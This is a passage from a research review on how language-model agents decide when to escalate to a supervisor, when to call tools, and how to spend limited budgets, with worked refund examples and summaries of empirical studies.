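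Most of this evidence comes from simulated experts and from classifiers that researchers could retrain, but a developer who uses a finished language model can usually change only the rule for when to escalate. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later two-stage methods that choose among several experts. This is closer to the situation of an agent that can ask either a billing clerk or a technician. Such an agent needs a record of how often each person was right on each kind of case.

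### The refund case with a supervisor

In the blender case, the agent is 70% sure that the claim is valid. A wrong refund costs $200, and a wrong refusal costs $100. A $1 look-up is right 90% of the time. Suppose the agent can also ask a supervisor, who costs $15 and is right 98% of the time, whatever the record shows.

The record contradicts 34 of every 100 claims. Refusing all 34 costs $700, because 7 of them are valid. If the supervisor decides them instead, she gets 2% wrong, at an expected cost of $122. This saves $578, or $17 per claim, which is more than her $15 fee for each one, so the agent should escalate them.

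The record supports the other 66 claims. Refunding them costs $600, whereas the supervisor's mistakes on them would cost $138. She would save $462, or $7.00 per claim. That is less than her fee, so the agent should pay these refunds itself.

| Strategy | Fees per claim | Losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | $0 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Supervisor alone | $15.00 | $2.60 | $17.60 |
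| Look-up alone | $1.00 | $13.00 | $14.00 |
| Look-up, then supervisor if the record contradicts the claim | $6.10 | $7.22 | $13.32 |

The unequal costs again give the agent two thresholds. With this supervisor available, it should refuse a claim on its own only if it is at least 81.4% sure that refusing is right, and refund on its own only if it is at least 91.4% sure that refunding is right. After a contradicting record, it is 79.4% sure that it should refuse, which is just below the threshold, so it should ask the supervisor. After a supporting record, it is 95.5% sure that it should refund, so it can do so without asking.

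Adding the supervisor to the look-up saves only 68 cents per claim, and the saving depends on her accuracy. On claims the record contradicts, she makes fewer mistakes than the agent if she is right more than 79.4% of the time. But the agent's mistakes on these claims are all $100 refusals, while most of hers would be $200 refunds, so she has to be right more than 88.5% of the time for her mistakes to cost less in total. To cover her fee as well, she has to be right 96.9% of the time, and a tired supervisor with a long queue could easily fall below that.

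The calculation also assumes that the record doesn't influence her. If she reads the same record and believes it, she will refuse the same seven valid claims the agent would have refused, and the shop will have paid $15 per claim for nothing. She is worth her fee only if she has other evidence, such as a photograph or a call to the customer, or judges the same evidence better than the agent does.

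### When to ask

In a longer task the agent also has to decide when to escalate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a rule for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. The same reasoning applies to handing over to a person, who usually costs more. At step t of a task with T steps, the small model should hand over if its belief that it will succeed is below:

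q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the probability that the larger model gets the task right, γ is the cost of handing over, and L is the cost of a wrong final answer. The first two terms are the threshold for a fallible reviewer, a − c/w, in different notation. In the last term, κ is the cost of each further step and T − t is the number of steps left. This term raises the threshold early in the task, because handing over then avoids more steps by the small model.

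The formula compares only handing over now and finishing alone. A third option is to work a little longer and then decide, since further steps may show whether the small model is on course. Shaikh calculated the best policy with this option included, then tested it and the formula on 40,000 simulated tasks of 40 steps each. The small model would succeed at 60% of the tasks and the larger one at 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step.

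The simple formula set a threshold of 83% after the first step, and the small model handed over 62% of the tasks at that point. The best policy kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the final step, where it rose to 75%. Waiting cost little and the evidence was good, so there was little reason to hand over a task before then. Overall, the best policy handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simple formula. It also spent less and reached 96.0% accuracy instead of 93.4%. Both accuracy figures exceed the larger model's own 90%, partly because the simulation assumes that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks, as Shaikh notes. If each step cost enough, the best policy would be to hand over immediately.

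Waiting helps only if the evidence is reliable. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed decisions to a person less often, although it needed more help.

Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 real programming tasks, with a small model that solved 62.3% of them and a larger one that solved 80.9%. The small model handed a task to the larger one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. This happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and overall accuracy rose to 74.7%. A system that always let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over needed over 40% more text to reach about the same accuracy. These totals count a word from the larger model the same as one from the smaller, which makes any system that hands over look more efficient than it is. The test also used a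 fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the best policy from the simulation works as well in practice.

A larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that a small one failed, so handing over the other 43 was wasted effort. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for tracking whether stepping in now would change the outcome, rather than the agent's chance of failure.

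By that measure, help is worth most just before an irreversible step. Shaikh's model has no such steps, since a mistake before the final answer only wastes computation. But its threshold jumps at the end because that is the last chance to get help, and the moment before an irreversible action is also a last chance, even in the middle of a task.

Suppose an agent is 85% sure that a refund is due. Paying it has an expected loss of $30. Escalating first has an expected cost of $17.30, including the supervisor's fee and her occasional mistakes, so it saves $12.70. If the agent instead pays first and asks afterwards, and the shop can recover only a quarter of any wrong payment, even a perfect supervisor would save at most $7.50 on average, which is half her fee. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

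An agent can also ask too early. The same paper notes that a user who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later call. For example, a supervisor who approves "refund the customer if the claim holds up" hasn't checked the amount or the account. The best time to ask is usually after the agent has done the easy, reversible work and knows exactly what it will do next, but before it acts.

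An irreversible step can do harm beyond its immediate effect because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early one limits which corrections are possible later. Yao and colleagues' shop allows one exchange per order, so if the agent exchanges one item too soon, the customer loses every other exchange they wanted. This additional harm makes w larger, which raises the threshold, so the agent should be more confident before taking such a step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

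Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested the timing of help in a simulated retailer's back office. They took runs in which an agent had failed, asked another model to replace one of the agent's actions, and let the agent continue from there. A strong model's repairs were 17.1 percentage points less effective when it had to replace the last action than when it could choose which action to replace. In a second test, the supervising model watched each run live and saw every irreversible action before it happened. It could intervene once, losing 5 points if it did, without knowing whether the run would fail. One of the best models at repairing failed runs was the worst of five in this second test, so skill at explaining mistakes afterwards is weak evidence that a reviewer will stop them in time.

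Irreversible errors also limit what an agent can learn on its own, because most learning methods rely on trying things and recovering from mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that in that case an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, if it asks in unfamiliar situations and what it learns carries over to similar ones.

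The threshold 1 − c/w leaves out the value an answer has in later cases. If the supervisor explains how the shop treats blenders damaged in the post, and the agent can use her explanation in later claims, asking her is worth more than the $17.00 it saves on the first claim.

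## How should several calls be planned when the budget is limited?

The rules so far value each call as if the agent had to act right after it. But an agent can often make several calls before it acts, and the value of one call may depend on which others it makes.

### When one call is worth nothing and two are worth a lot

Suppose someone has flipped two coins and covered them, and an agent wins $100 if it correctly says whether they match. A guess wins half the time, so acting now is worth $50. Uncovering one coin is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Uncovering both guarantees the $100, so it is worth $50 more than guessing. An agent that follows the one-step rule wouldn't pay to uncover the first coin, so it would never uncover the second. Agents face the same problem when they check whether two records agree, such as whether an order and a claim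 list the same address.

In the blender case too, two calls can together change a decision that neither could change alone. When the agent was 97% sure that the claim was valid, the order record was worth nothing, because even a contradiction wouldn't have changed its decision. Suppose the courier has a delivery report that also costs $1, is also right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the order record. If both contradict the customer, the agent's belief that the claim is valid falls to 29%, and it should refuse the claim.

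Out of 10,000 such claims, both sources would contradict 243 invalid ones and 97 valid ones. Refusing these would save $48,600 and cost $9,700, a gain of $3.89 per claim. The agent needs the courier's report only if the order record contradicts the claim, which happens 12.4% of the time, so the plan costs an average of $1.12 per claim. The net gain is $2.77 per claim, and an agent following the one-step rule would get none of it.

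To value a call fully, the agent has to include what it might do next. Write W(b) for the value of a belief b to an agent that can still make more calls:

W(b) = max { V(b), max over calls i of [ Σ P(y) · W(b_y) − c_i ] }

Here V(b) is the value of acting now, and c_i is the cost of call i. The one-step rule replaces W with V on the right-hand side, so it may underestimate a call's value but never overestimates it. If the agent's beliefs are sound and its budget is unlimited, a call that passes the one-step test is therefore always better than acting at once. The rule's mistakes are acting too soon and picking the wrong call.

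Designers use the one-step rule anyway because the full calculation grows so quickly. An agent can call ten tools in more than 3.6 million orders, before it considers their answers. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) offer a partial solution in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. When many tests each add a little evidence, their total follows a predictable pattern, as the average of many dice rolls does. A program can then estimate the value of a group of tests without going through every combination of results.

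An agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action, so a later observation can be worth more than an earlier one. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that this can happen even in simple models. Choosing one call at a time therefore lacks the guarantee it would have if each extra piece of information were worth less than the one before, in which case repeatedly taking the best next item would achieve at least about 63% of the highest possible total.

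Economists have found something similar for the quality of a single source. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that a very small amount of information typically has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must therefore bring increasing returns over some range. In the blender case at a 70% belief, an order record that is right 53% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent's belief stays above two-thirds even if the record contradicts it. A record that is right 60% of the time is worth $8, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $47.

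The result has exceptions, such as when the agent's belief is exactly two-thirds and even a slightly informative record can change its action. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) also shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures information, and that they always diminish under one natural measure.

### Pandora's box

For one kind of search, the best plan is easy to calculate. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes a searcher named Pandora who has a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize. She doesn't know how large each prize is, but she knows the probability of each possible size. She pays a fee for each box she opens, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. An agent faces a similar problem when it can ask several services for a solution and will use only the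 best one.

Weitzman gives each box an index z. If X is the unknown prize and c is the fee, z is the solution to:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

The left side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a prize of z, counting no improvement as zero. If Pandora already held a prize worth exactly z, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Her best plan is to keep opening the closed box with the highest index until her best prize exceeds every remaining index. Each index depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare different orders of opening the boxes.

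For example, suppose a risky box has a 20% chance of holding 100, a safer box has an 80% chance of holding 50, and both are otherwise empty. Each costs 5 to open. The risky box's index is 75, because 20% of the difference between 100 and 75 is 5. The safer box's index is 43.75, because 80% of the difference between 50 and 43.75 is 5. Pandora should open the risky box first, even though its average prize is 20 and the safer box's is 40.

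If she opens the long shot first and finds the 100, she can stop and save the other fee. If she starts with the safer box, she should open the long shot whatever she finds, because even 50 is below its index. She therefore always pays both fees, 10 in total, compared with an average of 9 if she starts with the long shot. Her average prize is 52 in either order, so starting with the long shot leaves her with an average of 43 instead of 42. Under the one-step rule, she would start with the safer box, because opening it alone is worth 35 after the fee, compared with 15 for the long shot.

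Weitzman's own example is a company that can research two technologies but will use only one. The first would save it 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing, and researching it costs more and takes longer. The company should still research the riskier technology first, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the other order. In both examples, the best order raises the expected value by less than 3%, so an agent with only rough probabilities may gain little from calculating it.

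When every box could hold the same prize, the rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest probability of success per dollar. Suppose an agent needs one document, which has a 30% chance of being in an archive that costs $1 to search and a 60% chance of being in one that costs $3. The agent should search the $1 archive first, for an average total of $3.10, compared with $3.40 if it starts with the $3 archive.

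Researchers have applied the idea to language models. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new answer from one model as another identical box, which gives a rule for when to stop generating. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) uses estimated indices to decide which model to query next.

Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't extend easily to other problems. The rule assumes that the contents of one box reveal nothing about another, and that Pandora has no deadline. It also assumes that she must open a box before taking its prize, whereas an agent can act without checking. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that the order and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a box unopened. If Pandora may do so in the example above, she should open the long shot and, if it is empty, take the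 safer box unopened. This raises her expected result from 43 to 47.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a language model can plan this way, using a variant of Pandora's problem. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, or it can commit to a box and take whatever is inside. If the agent is 90% sure of a box and γ is 0.8, it should commit, because even a successful check would leave it with only 0.8. According to Ding and colleagues, the optimal policy is to check the most likely box until the probability of some box exceeds γ, then commit to that box.

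They gave 100 of these games to Qwen3-8B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In some versions the prompt stated the probability that each box held the prize.

| Version | Games that matched the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities stated, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities stated, without reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities not stated, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
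| Probabilities not stated, without reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The optimal policy depends on the probabilities, so a low match rate is expected when the model doesn't know them. But the 94% result shows that even a small model can weigh checking against committing if it receives the probabilities and has room to reason.

Their method therefore estimates the probabilities separately and adds them to the model's prompt. They tried it on two more realistic tasks. In one, the model answered factual questions and could first search for a relevant text, but searching reduced its reward by between 35% and 90%. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. The researchers corrected it using questions with known answers, which cut the gap to 3 points.

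With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model searched more often when the search cost was low and less often when it was high. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.213 for always searching and 0.226 for never searching.

In the other task, the agent had to get an answer from a data file in an unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format and run its code. A tiny separate model predicted each feature from the file's name and was right 67% of the time, which was close to the best possible from names alone. Adding its predictions to the prompt raised the agent's reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, raised it to 0.259 without the predictions and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without them always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty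 for running code was small.

These gains of 3% to 5% are much smaller than in the box game, where stating the probabilities raised the reward by 31%. The game's probabilities were exact, but in a real task the agent must estimate them. Ding and colleagues also found that the benefit in the file task shrank as the predictions got worse.

### The price of budget

Pandora pays for each box but can open as many as she likes. An agent with a fixed budget also has to consider what else the money could buy. A call that brings $3 of improvement per dollar is worth making, unless the same dollar could bring $6 if spent elsewhere.

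Suppose the agent has a budget B and a list of calls, and call i has value v_i and cost c_i. Suppose also that the values simply add up, for example because each call is about a different claim. Put a price λ on each dollar of the budget, and choose the calls that make the sum of v_i − λc_i as large as possible. The agent can now judge each call separately, and should buy it if:

v_i / c_i ≥ λ

If the chosen calls cost more than B, raising λ removes calls until the rest fit. If the remaining calls use exactly the whole budget, no other set within the budget has a higher total value. This is because a set's value equals its total of v_i − λc_i plus λ times its cost. The chosen set has the highest possible total of v_i − λc_i, and no set within the budget costs more than it does.

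Suppose the agent has $20 to spend on these calls, each for a different claim:

| Call | Value | Cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | $47 | $1 | 47 |
| Courier's report | $24 | $4 | 6 |
| Supervisor | $45 | $15 | 3 |
| Manufacturer's inspection | $30 | $20 | 1.5 |

All four calls are worth more than they cost, so an agent with no budget limit would buy them all for $40. With a $20 budget, it should buy the first three, and λ can be anything above 1.5 and up to 3. With $5, it should buy only the order record and the courier's report, and λ rises above 3. The same reasoning applies to other scarce resources, such as a reviewer's time.

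The rule can fail when calls are large compared with the budget. With $16, the agent can afford the order record and the supervisor, which are worth $92 together. But if it buys in order of value per dollar, it takes the order record and the courier's report, worth $71 together, and then can't afford the supervisor. The loss can't exceed the value of the first call that doesn't fit, so the loss matters little when the agent makes many small calls.

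Another difficulty is that spending a small amount may achieve nothing. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, divided a fixed number of tokens among mathematics problems. A model that stops reasoning too early on a hard problem gets it wrong, so the tokens are wasted. Its chance of success rises steeply once its reasoning passes a certain length, then levels off or falls. Their system predicts this minimum length for each problem and adjusts λ, raising it if the problems together would use too many tokens and lowering it if they would use too few. A problem gets no tokens if its expected benefit is less than the final λ multiplied by the number of tokens it would need. When tokens were scarce, this system was up to three times as accurate as giving every problem an equal share.

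### Choosing tools when costs differ

Agents often have access to far more tools than a task needs. A common remedy is to rank the tools by relevance and show the model only the top few. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that no cut-off based on relevance alone can be right in general when costs differ. Suppose one tool has a 60% chance of being useful and costs 6 units, and another has a 40% chance and costs 1. If λ is 0.2 per unit, the agent should take only the second tool, because its chance of being useful per unit of cost is 0.4, which is above λ, while the first tool's is 0.1. But any relevance cut-off low enough to include the second tool would also include the first.

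Ranking tools by relevance divided by cost solves this problem only if the value of a set of tools is the sum of their separate values. Many tasks require a complete set of tools. For example, an agent may need both a customer's profile and her order to process a return, so either look-up alone achieves nothing. In such cases, a rule that considers only the next tool would stop too early, so Feng and colleagues compare stopping with the best result from any longer list of tools.

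Their method goes down the ranked list of tools before the agent starts work and decides after each one whether to stop. They trained it on past tasks for which they knew the required tools. They scored a set of tools 1 if it included every required tool and 0 otherwise, then subtracted λ times its cost. At each point on the list, they trained the method to predict whether stopping would score at least as high as the best continuation, and mistakes counted more when the difference in score was larger. When the method is deployed, the required tools are unknown, so it uses the relevance scores, the costs and its position on the list.

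They tested the method on 1,343 tasks in five areas, but the main test used 67 of these, from Yao and colleagues' simulated shop. With equal costs and λ at 0.12, the method averaged 0.400 in the shop, compared with 0.376 for a cut-off on relevance and 0.300 for the best fixed number of tools, chosen with hindsight. With very unequal costs, the method averaged 0.298, compared with 0.273 for a cut-off on relevance per unit of cost. That simpler cut-off had the highest average on a set of 28 airline tasks, but that was too few to show which method was better.

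These figures come from replaying recorded tasks. In a live test in the shop, the method showed the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven read-only tools, 37% fewer than full access. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks with the shorter list and 58% with all seven tools. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out some harm from a shorter list. Leaving out a necessary tool clearly does harm, since success fell from 67% to 24% when the researchers gave the agent the required set minus one tool.

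The method chooses the whole list before any tool has returned a result, so it can't use one result to decide about the next call, as Pandora does when she opens boxes one at a time.

### Showing an agent its budget

A developer can also set a limit on tool calls and leave the planning to the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that raising the limit achieved little. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions that required searching the web, and limited how many times it could use each of two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages.

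| Maximum uses per tool | Budget shown | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With a limit of 100, the agent made only about 14 searches per question, usually stopping because it thought it had the answer or was stuck. The researchers then added a short guide on how to search with a large or small budget, and after each result they showed the agent how many uses remained. With a limit of 10, this agent was about as accurate as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, at a 31% lower cost. It cost more than the ordinary agent with a limit of 10, so part of the improvement came from using the budget more fully.

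Liu and colleagues also built a system that plans its searches around the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer, and uses what is left for new attempts. With a limit of 100, it reached 24.6% accuracy.

The models in that study, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Newer models get more done with a small budget, but they still have trouble dividing it. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and raised their limit from 20 actions to 40. Claude Opus 5 rarely needed more than 20, and its success rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate rose from 3% to 13%, but it spent many of the extra actions rereading files and repeating commands.

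An agent that can see its budget may still exceed it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong models often overspent a fixed budget by retrying repeatedly, even though they received an update after every call.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how models divide a budget by giving them six problems at once. They set the budget at 20% or 80% of what each model would use without a limit. They also ran every problem separately at several budgets, so they could work out with hindsight which division would have solved the most. That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons. With tools and the tighter budget, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.8 out of six abstract puzzles, while the best division would have solved 4.9. On the same kind of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3.8, close to the 3.9 that its best division would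 have solved.

When the budget was tight, most models failed to solve a problem mainly because they had used the budget on other problems. When it was looser, they more often stopped working on a problem they could have solved. The researchers then made three of the models take one step on every problem before taking a second step on any. This helped all three with programming, where test results show whether more work is likely to be useful, but it sometimes made results worse in mathematics and abstract puzzles.

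A model may also understand how to budget but fail to do it while working. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a series of 60 calculation problems of eight types, three common and five rare. The models could write up to three reusable programs, each of which would solve every later problem of its type. A good strategy is to wait until a type appears a second time before writing a program for it.

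In an equivalent game about collecting coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a colour on its first appearance 4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 24% of the time. When they had to write real programs, the rates were 99% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was still 92% when it had to write code but the score didn't depend on whether the code worked.

Agents are also poor at predicting how much budget a task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five models at each step of a task and asked how much more budget they would need. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that were going to fail, they usually still predicted that success was possible after using 60% of the budget. Ending a run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to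 4.2 percentage points.

Some developers train models to budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) shows a search agent its remaining budget during the first part of training, then removes the display so the agent learns to budget without it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with many different limits on steps, tool calls or tokens.

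### Evidence that repeats itself

The plan to check both the order record and the courier's report assumed that their errors were independent. Suppose the courier's report is a copy of the order record. The second look-up then adds no information, but an agent that thinks the two are independent will refuse every claim that the record contradicts. It expects to gain $2.77 per claim but loses $5.42, including the cost of the look-ups. Language-model agents can easily make this mistake, because several agents may run on the same model or read the same search results.

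Papamarkou and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage. One of their examples is finding the cause of a computer outage, where one agent reads the logs and another reviews recent changes to the code. A controller keeps a probability for each possible cause and updates it after each report:

new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × P(report | h)^α

Here h is a possible cause, and P(report | h) is how probable the report would be if h were true. The sign ∝ means the controller rescales the results to add up to 1. When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule. A smaller α gives the report less weight, and at 0 the controller ignores it.

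For example, suppose the controller puts the chance that a recent code change caused the outage at 50%. It asks a model that is right 80% of the time, and the model answers that the change was the cause. The controller asks twice more and gets the same answer. If it treats the three answers as independent, its belief rises to 98.5%. If the model is only repeating its first answer, the belief should stay at 80%, which is what the formula gives with α at one-third. With α at one-half, the belief is 89%. A controller that wrongly reached 98.5% might restart the system without asking an engineer.

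The controller can set α from each agent's record, lowering it for agents that gave low probabilities to what turned out to be true. But the same α applies to all of an agent's reports, so if the controller lowers it because the agent repeats itself, the agent's first answer also counts for less, even though it was new information. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore also suggest modelling the dependence between reports directly, for example by making the probability of each report depend on what the agent said earlier. This requires data on how often the sources make the same mistakes.

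### The case for a separate controller

This update is part of the controller that Papamarkou and colleagues would put outside the language model. They point to evidence that language models often don't revise their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. In particular, Good's theorem relies on an agent's present belief being the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Language models' predictions often break this condition as they read more text, so their estimates of what another call would add may be unreliable. A separate controller could also learn across tasks how reliable each tool is, and developers could inspect its beliefs.

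Papamarkou and colleagues respond to three alternative views, one of which is that the language model itself should reason by Bayes' rule. They reply that this still takes too much computation, and that even such a model would need some way to weigh its beliefs against costs and consequences.

Others think good prompts are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that there is little evidence that current agents perform worse without an explicit controller, and they base their argument for one on longer tasks.

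The third alternative is to choose actions without explicit beliefs, for example by reinforcement learning or by guarding against the worst case. The argument for explicit beliefs is that they are useful when a system has to compare the value of more information with its cost, or decide when to hand over to a person.

Their paper contains no experiments, and other studies support only parts of the proposal. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, a separate estimate of the probabilities helped, but the language model still made the decisions, and did so almost perfectly in the box game. *Scores Are Not Decisions* uses a separate controller, but it learns directly from the results of stopping and continuing and keeps no beliefs of the kind Papamarkou and colleagues want. It also did better than a version that stopped once it predicted that the agent was likely enough to have enough tools. *AllocBench* offers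 some support for a separate controller, because models that budgeted well in a simple game stopped doing so when they also had to write the programs.

The calculation would grow for a controller as it does for any other planner. Papamarkou and colleagues would let the controller use one-step estimates or learned approximations to keep it fast. With one-step estimates, it would still skip the first of two look-ups that are valuable only together.

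## Do language models call tools when it pays?

Most current agents let the language model decide whether to search, run code or answer from memory. Researchers test how well models decide by running the same question with and without a tool, or by asking the model for its answer just before and just after a call.

### The same question with and without a tool

Wu and colleagues put each question to a model under three conditions: first with no tool, then with a tool it had to use, and finally with a tool it could choose to use. Comparing the first two results shows how much the tool helps on that question, and the third run tests the model's choice.

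Three criteria for judging a tool call are need, utility and affordability. A model needs the tool if its answer without it would score below an acceptable level. The call's utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, so it can be negative. The average utility over similar questions is the value of information. A call is affordable if the gain justifies the cost. For example, a model limited to 100 calls should use them on the 100 questions with the largest gains.

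In the main test, the model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations. About half of the names had no Wikipedia page. Another model split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share that were correct. The table also gives, in brackets, the percentage of questions on which each model searched.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
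|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

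No model scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions and scored no better than it did without searching. It searched about as often as the hindsight policy did, so its main problem was searching on the wrong questions. Mistral's model never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

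The last column overstates what any real policy could reach, because it uses the better of two answers after both have been scored. An agent has to decide whether to search before it knows what the search will return. Some of the apparent gain is also luck, since GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and one of the two would often score higher even if searching made no difference.

This effect can be large. If a model has an 85% chance of being right on every question, with or without search, no rule about when to search could raise its accuracy above 85%, but picking the better of two independent answers afterwards would give 98%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller. One could measure it by running every question twice without search and keeping the better answer.

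Wu and colleagues call the hindsight score of 0.94 an upper bound. GPT-5.5 scores 0.86 by always searching, so the best it could do in practice on these questions is between 0.86 and 0.94.

When the models could make only a limited number of searches, the questions they searched on had little overlap with those where searching would have helped most. Most of them searched less when the prompt gave a higher price per search, but they still went over budget.

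### How often a call helps

An average can hide a mixture of gains and losses. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers into low, middle and high scores, and counted how many moved up or down when the model had to search:

| Score without search | Questions | Improved | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle | 350 | 154 | 188 | 8 |
| High | 150 | 0 | 102 | 48 |
| All | 500 | 154 | 290 | 56 |

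The middle group runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so some of the 290 answers in the "same" column may have changed a lot. Still, searching helped on 44% of the questions where the model needed help and hurt on 32% of those it could already answer well.

One of the names was "Sky Blue". Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and made no mistakes. When it searched, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so it wrote about football instead and its score fell to 0.58.

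The value of the same tool can differ greatly between models. On 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born, forcing the models to search raised the six open models' scores by between 0.25 and 0.48 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. Every answer was either right or wrong, so we can work out from the scores that searching corrected GPT-5.5 on about 11% of the questions and misled it on about 19%. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched on 49% of the questions. The models saw only short extracts from search results and had to keep their answers brief, so an agent that can read whole pages might gain more.

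Even a calculator, which makes no mistakes, can be unnecessary or lower a model's accuracy. GPT-5.5 could solve 99% of one set of multiplications without a calculator, but it used one on 66% of them. Llama 3.2 3B used a calculator on 97% of a set of word problems, and its accuracy fell from 18% to 2% because it often failed to incorporate the calculator into its solution.

*ToolGate* measures the effect of each tool call within a longer run. Its agent answers multiple-choice questions about images and has six tools, including ones that read text and detect objects. The researchers made the agent commit to an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these, 11.8% turned a wrong answer right, 9.9% turned a right answer wrong, and 78.3% left the answer unchanged.

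A call can be worth making even if it turns out to change nothing. In the blender case, looking up the order was worth $47 on average, even though the agent would have kept its original decision after 66% of look-ups. Some of the unchanged answers may also have changed later, once the agent combined the result with another. The 9.9% is more worrying because it cancels most of the gain, so that on average a call raised the chance of a right answer by only 1.9 percentage points.

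Part of the harm seems to come from agents trusting tools too much. In one experiment, researchers showed an agent a picture of an object along with a false report that a detector had found no such object. The agent's estimate of the probability that the object was visible averaged 14%, compared with 99% when the report was correct. Telling the agent to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the 14% average only to 46%.

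*ToolGate*'s remedy is a small program that approves or rejects each call the agent proposes. It reads the question, the agent's reasoning so far, the earlier results and the proposed call. The researchers trained it to approve calls like those that had corrected an answer in a run that ended well. If it rejects a call, the agent receives a standard message and carries on.

This gate cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Across two models, it reduced token use to between 64% and 69% of the original, with about the same average accuracy. Training it on runs from the same kinds of questions raised accuracy by 1.65 points for the one model tested this way. The gate may block calls that help only later, because it was trained to treat those as useless.

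### Newer models

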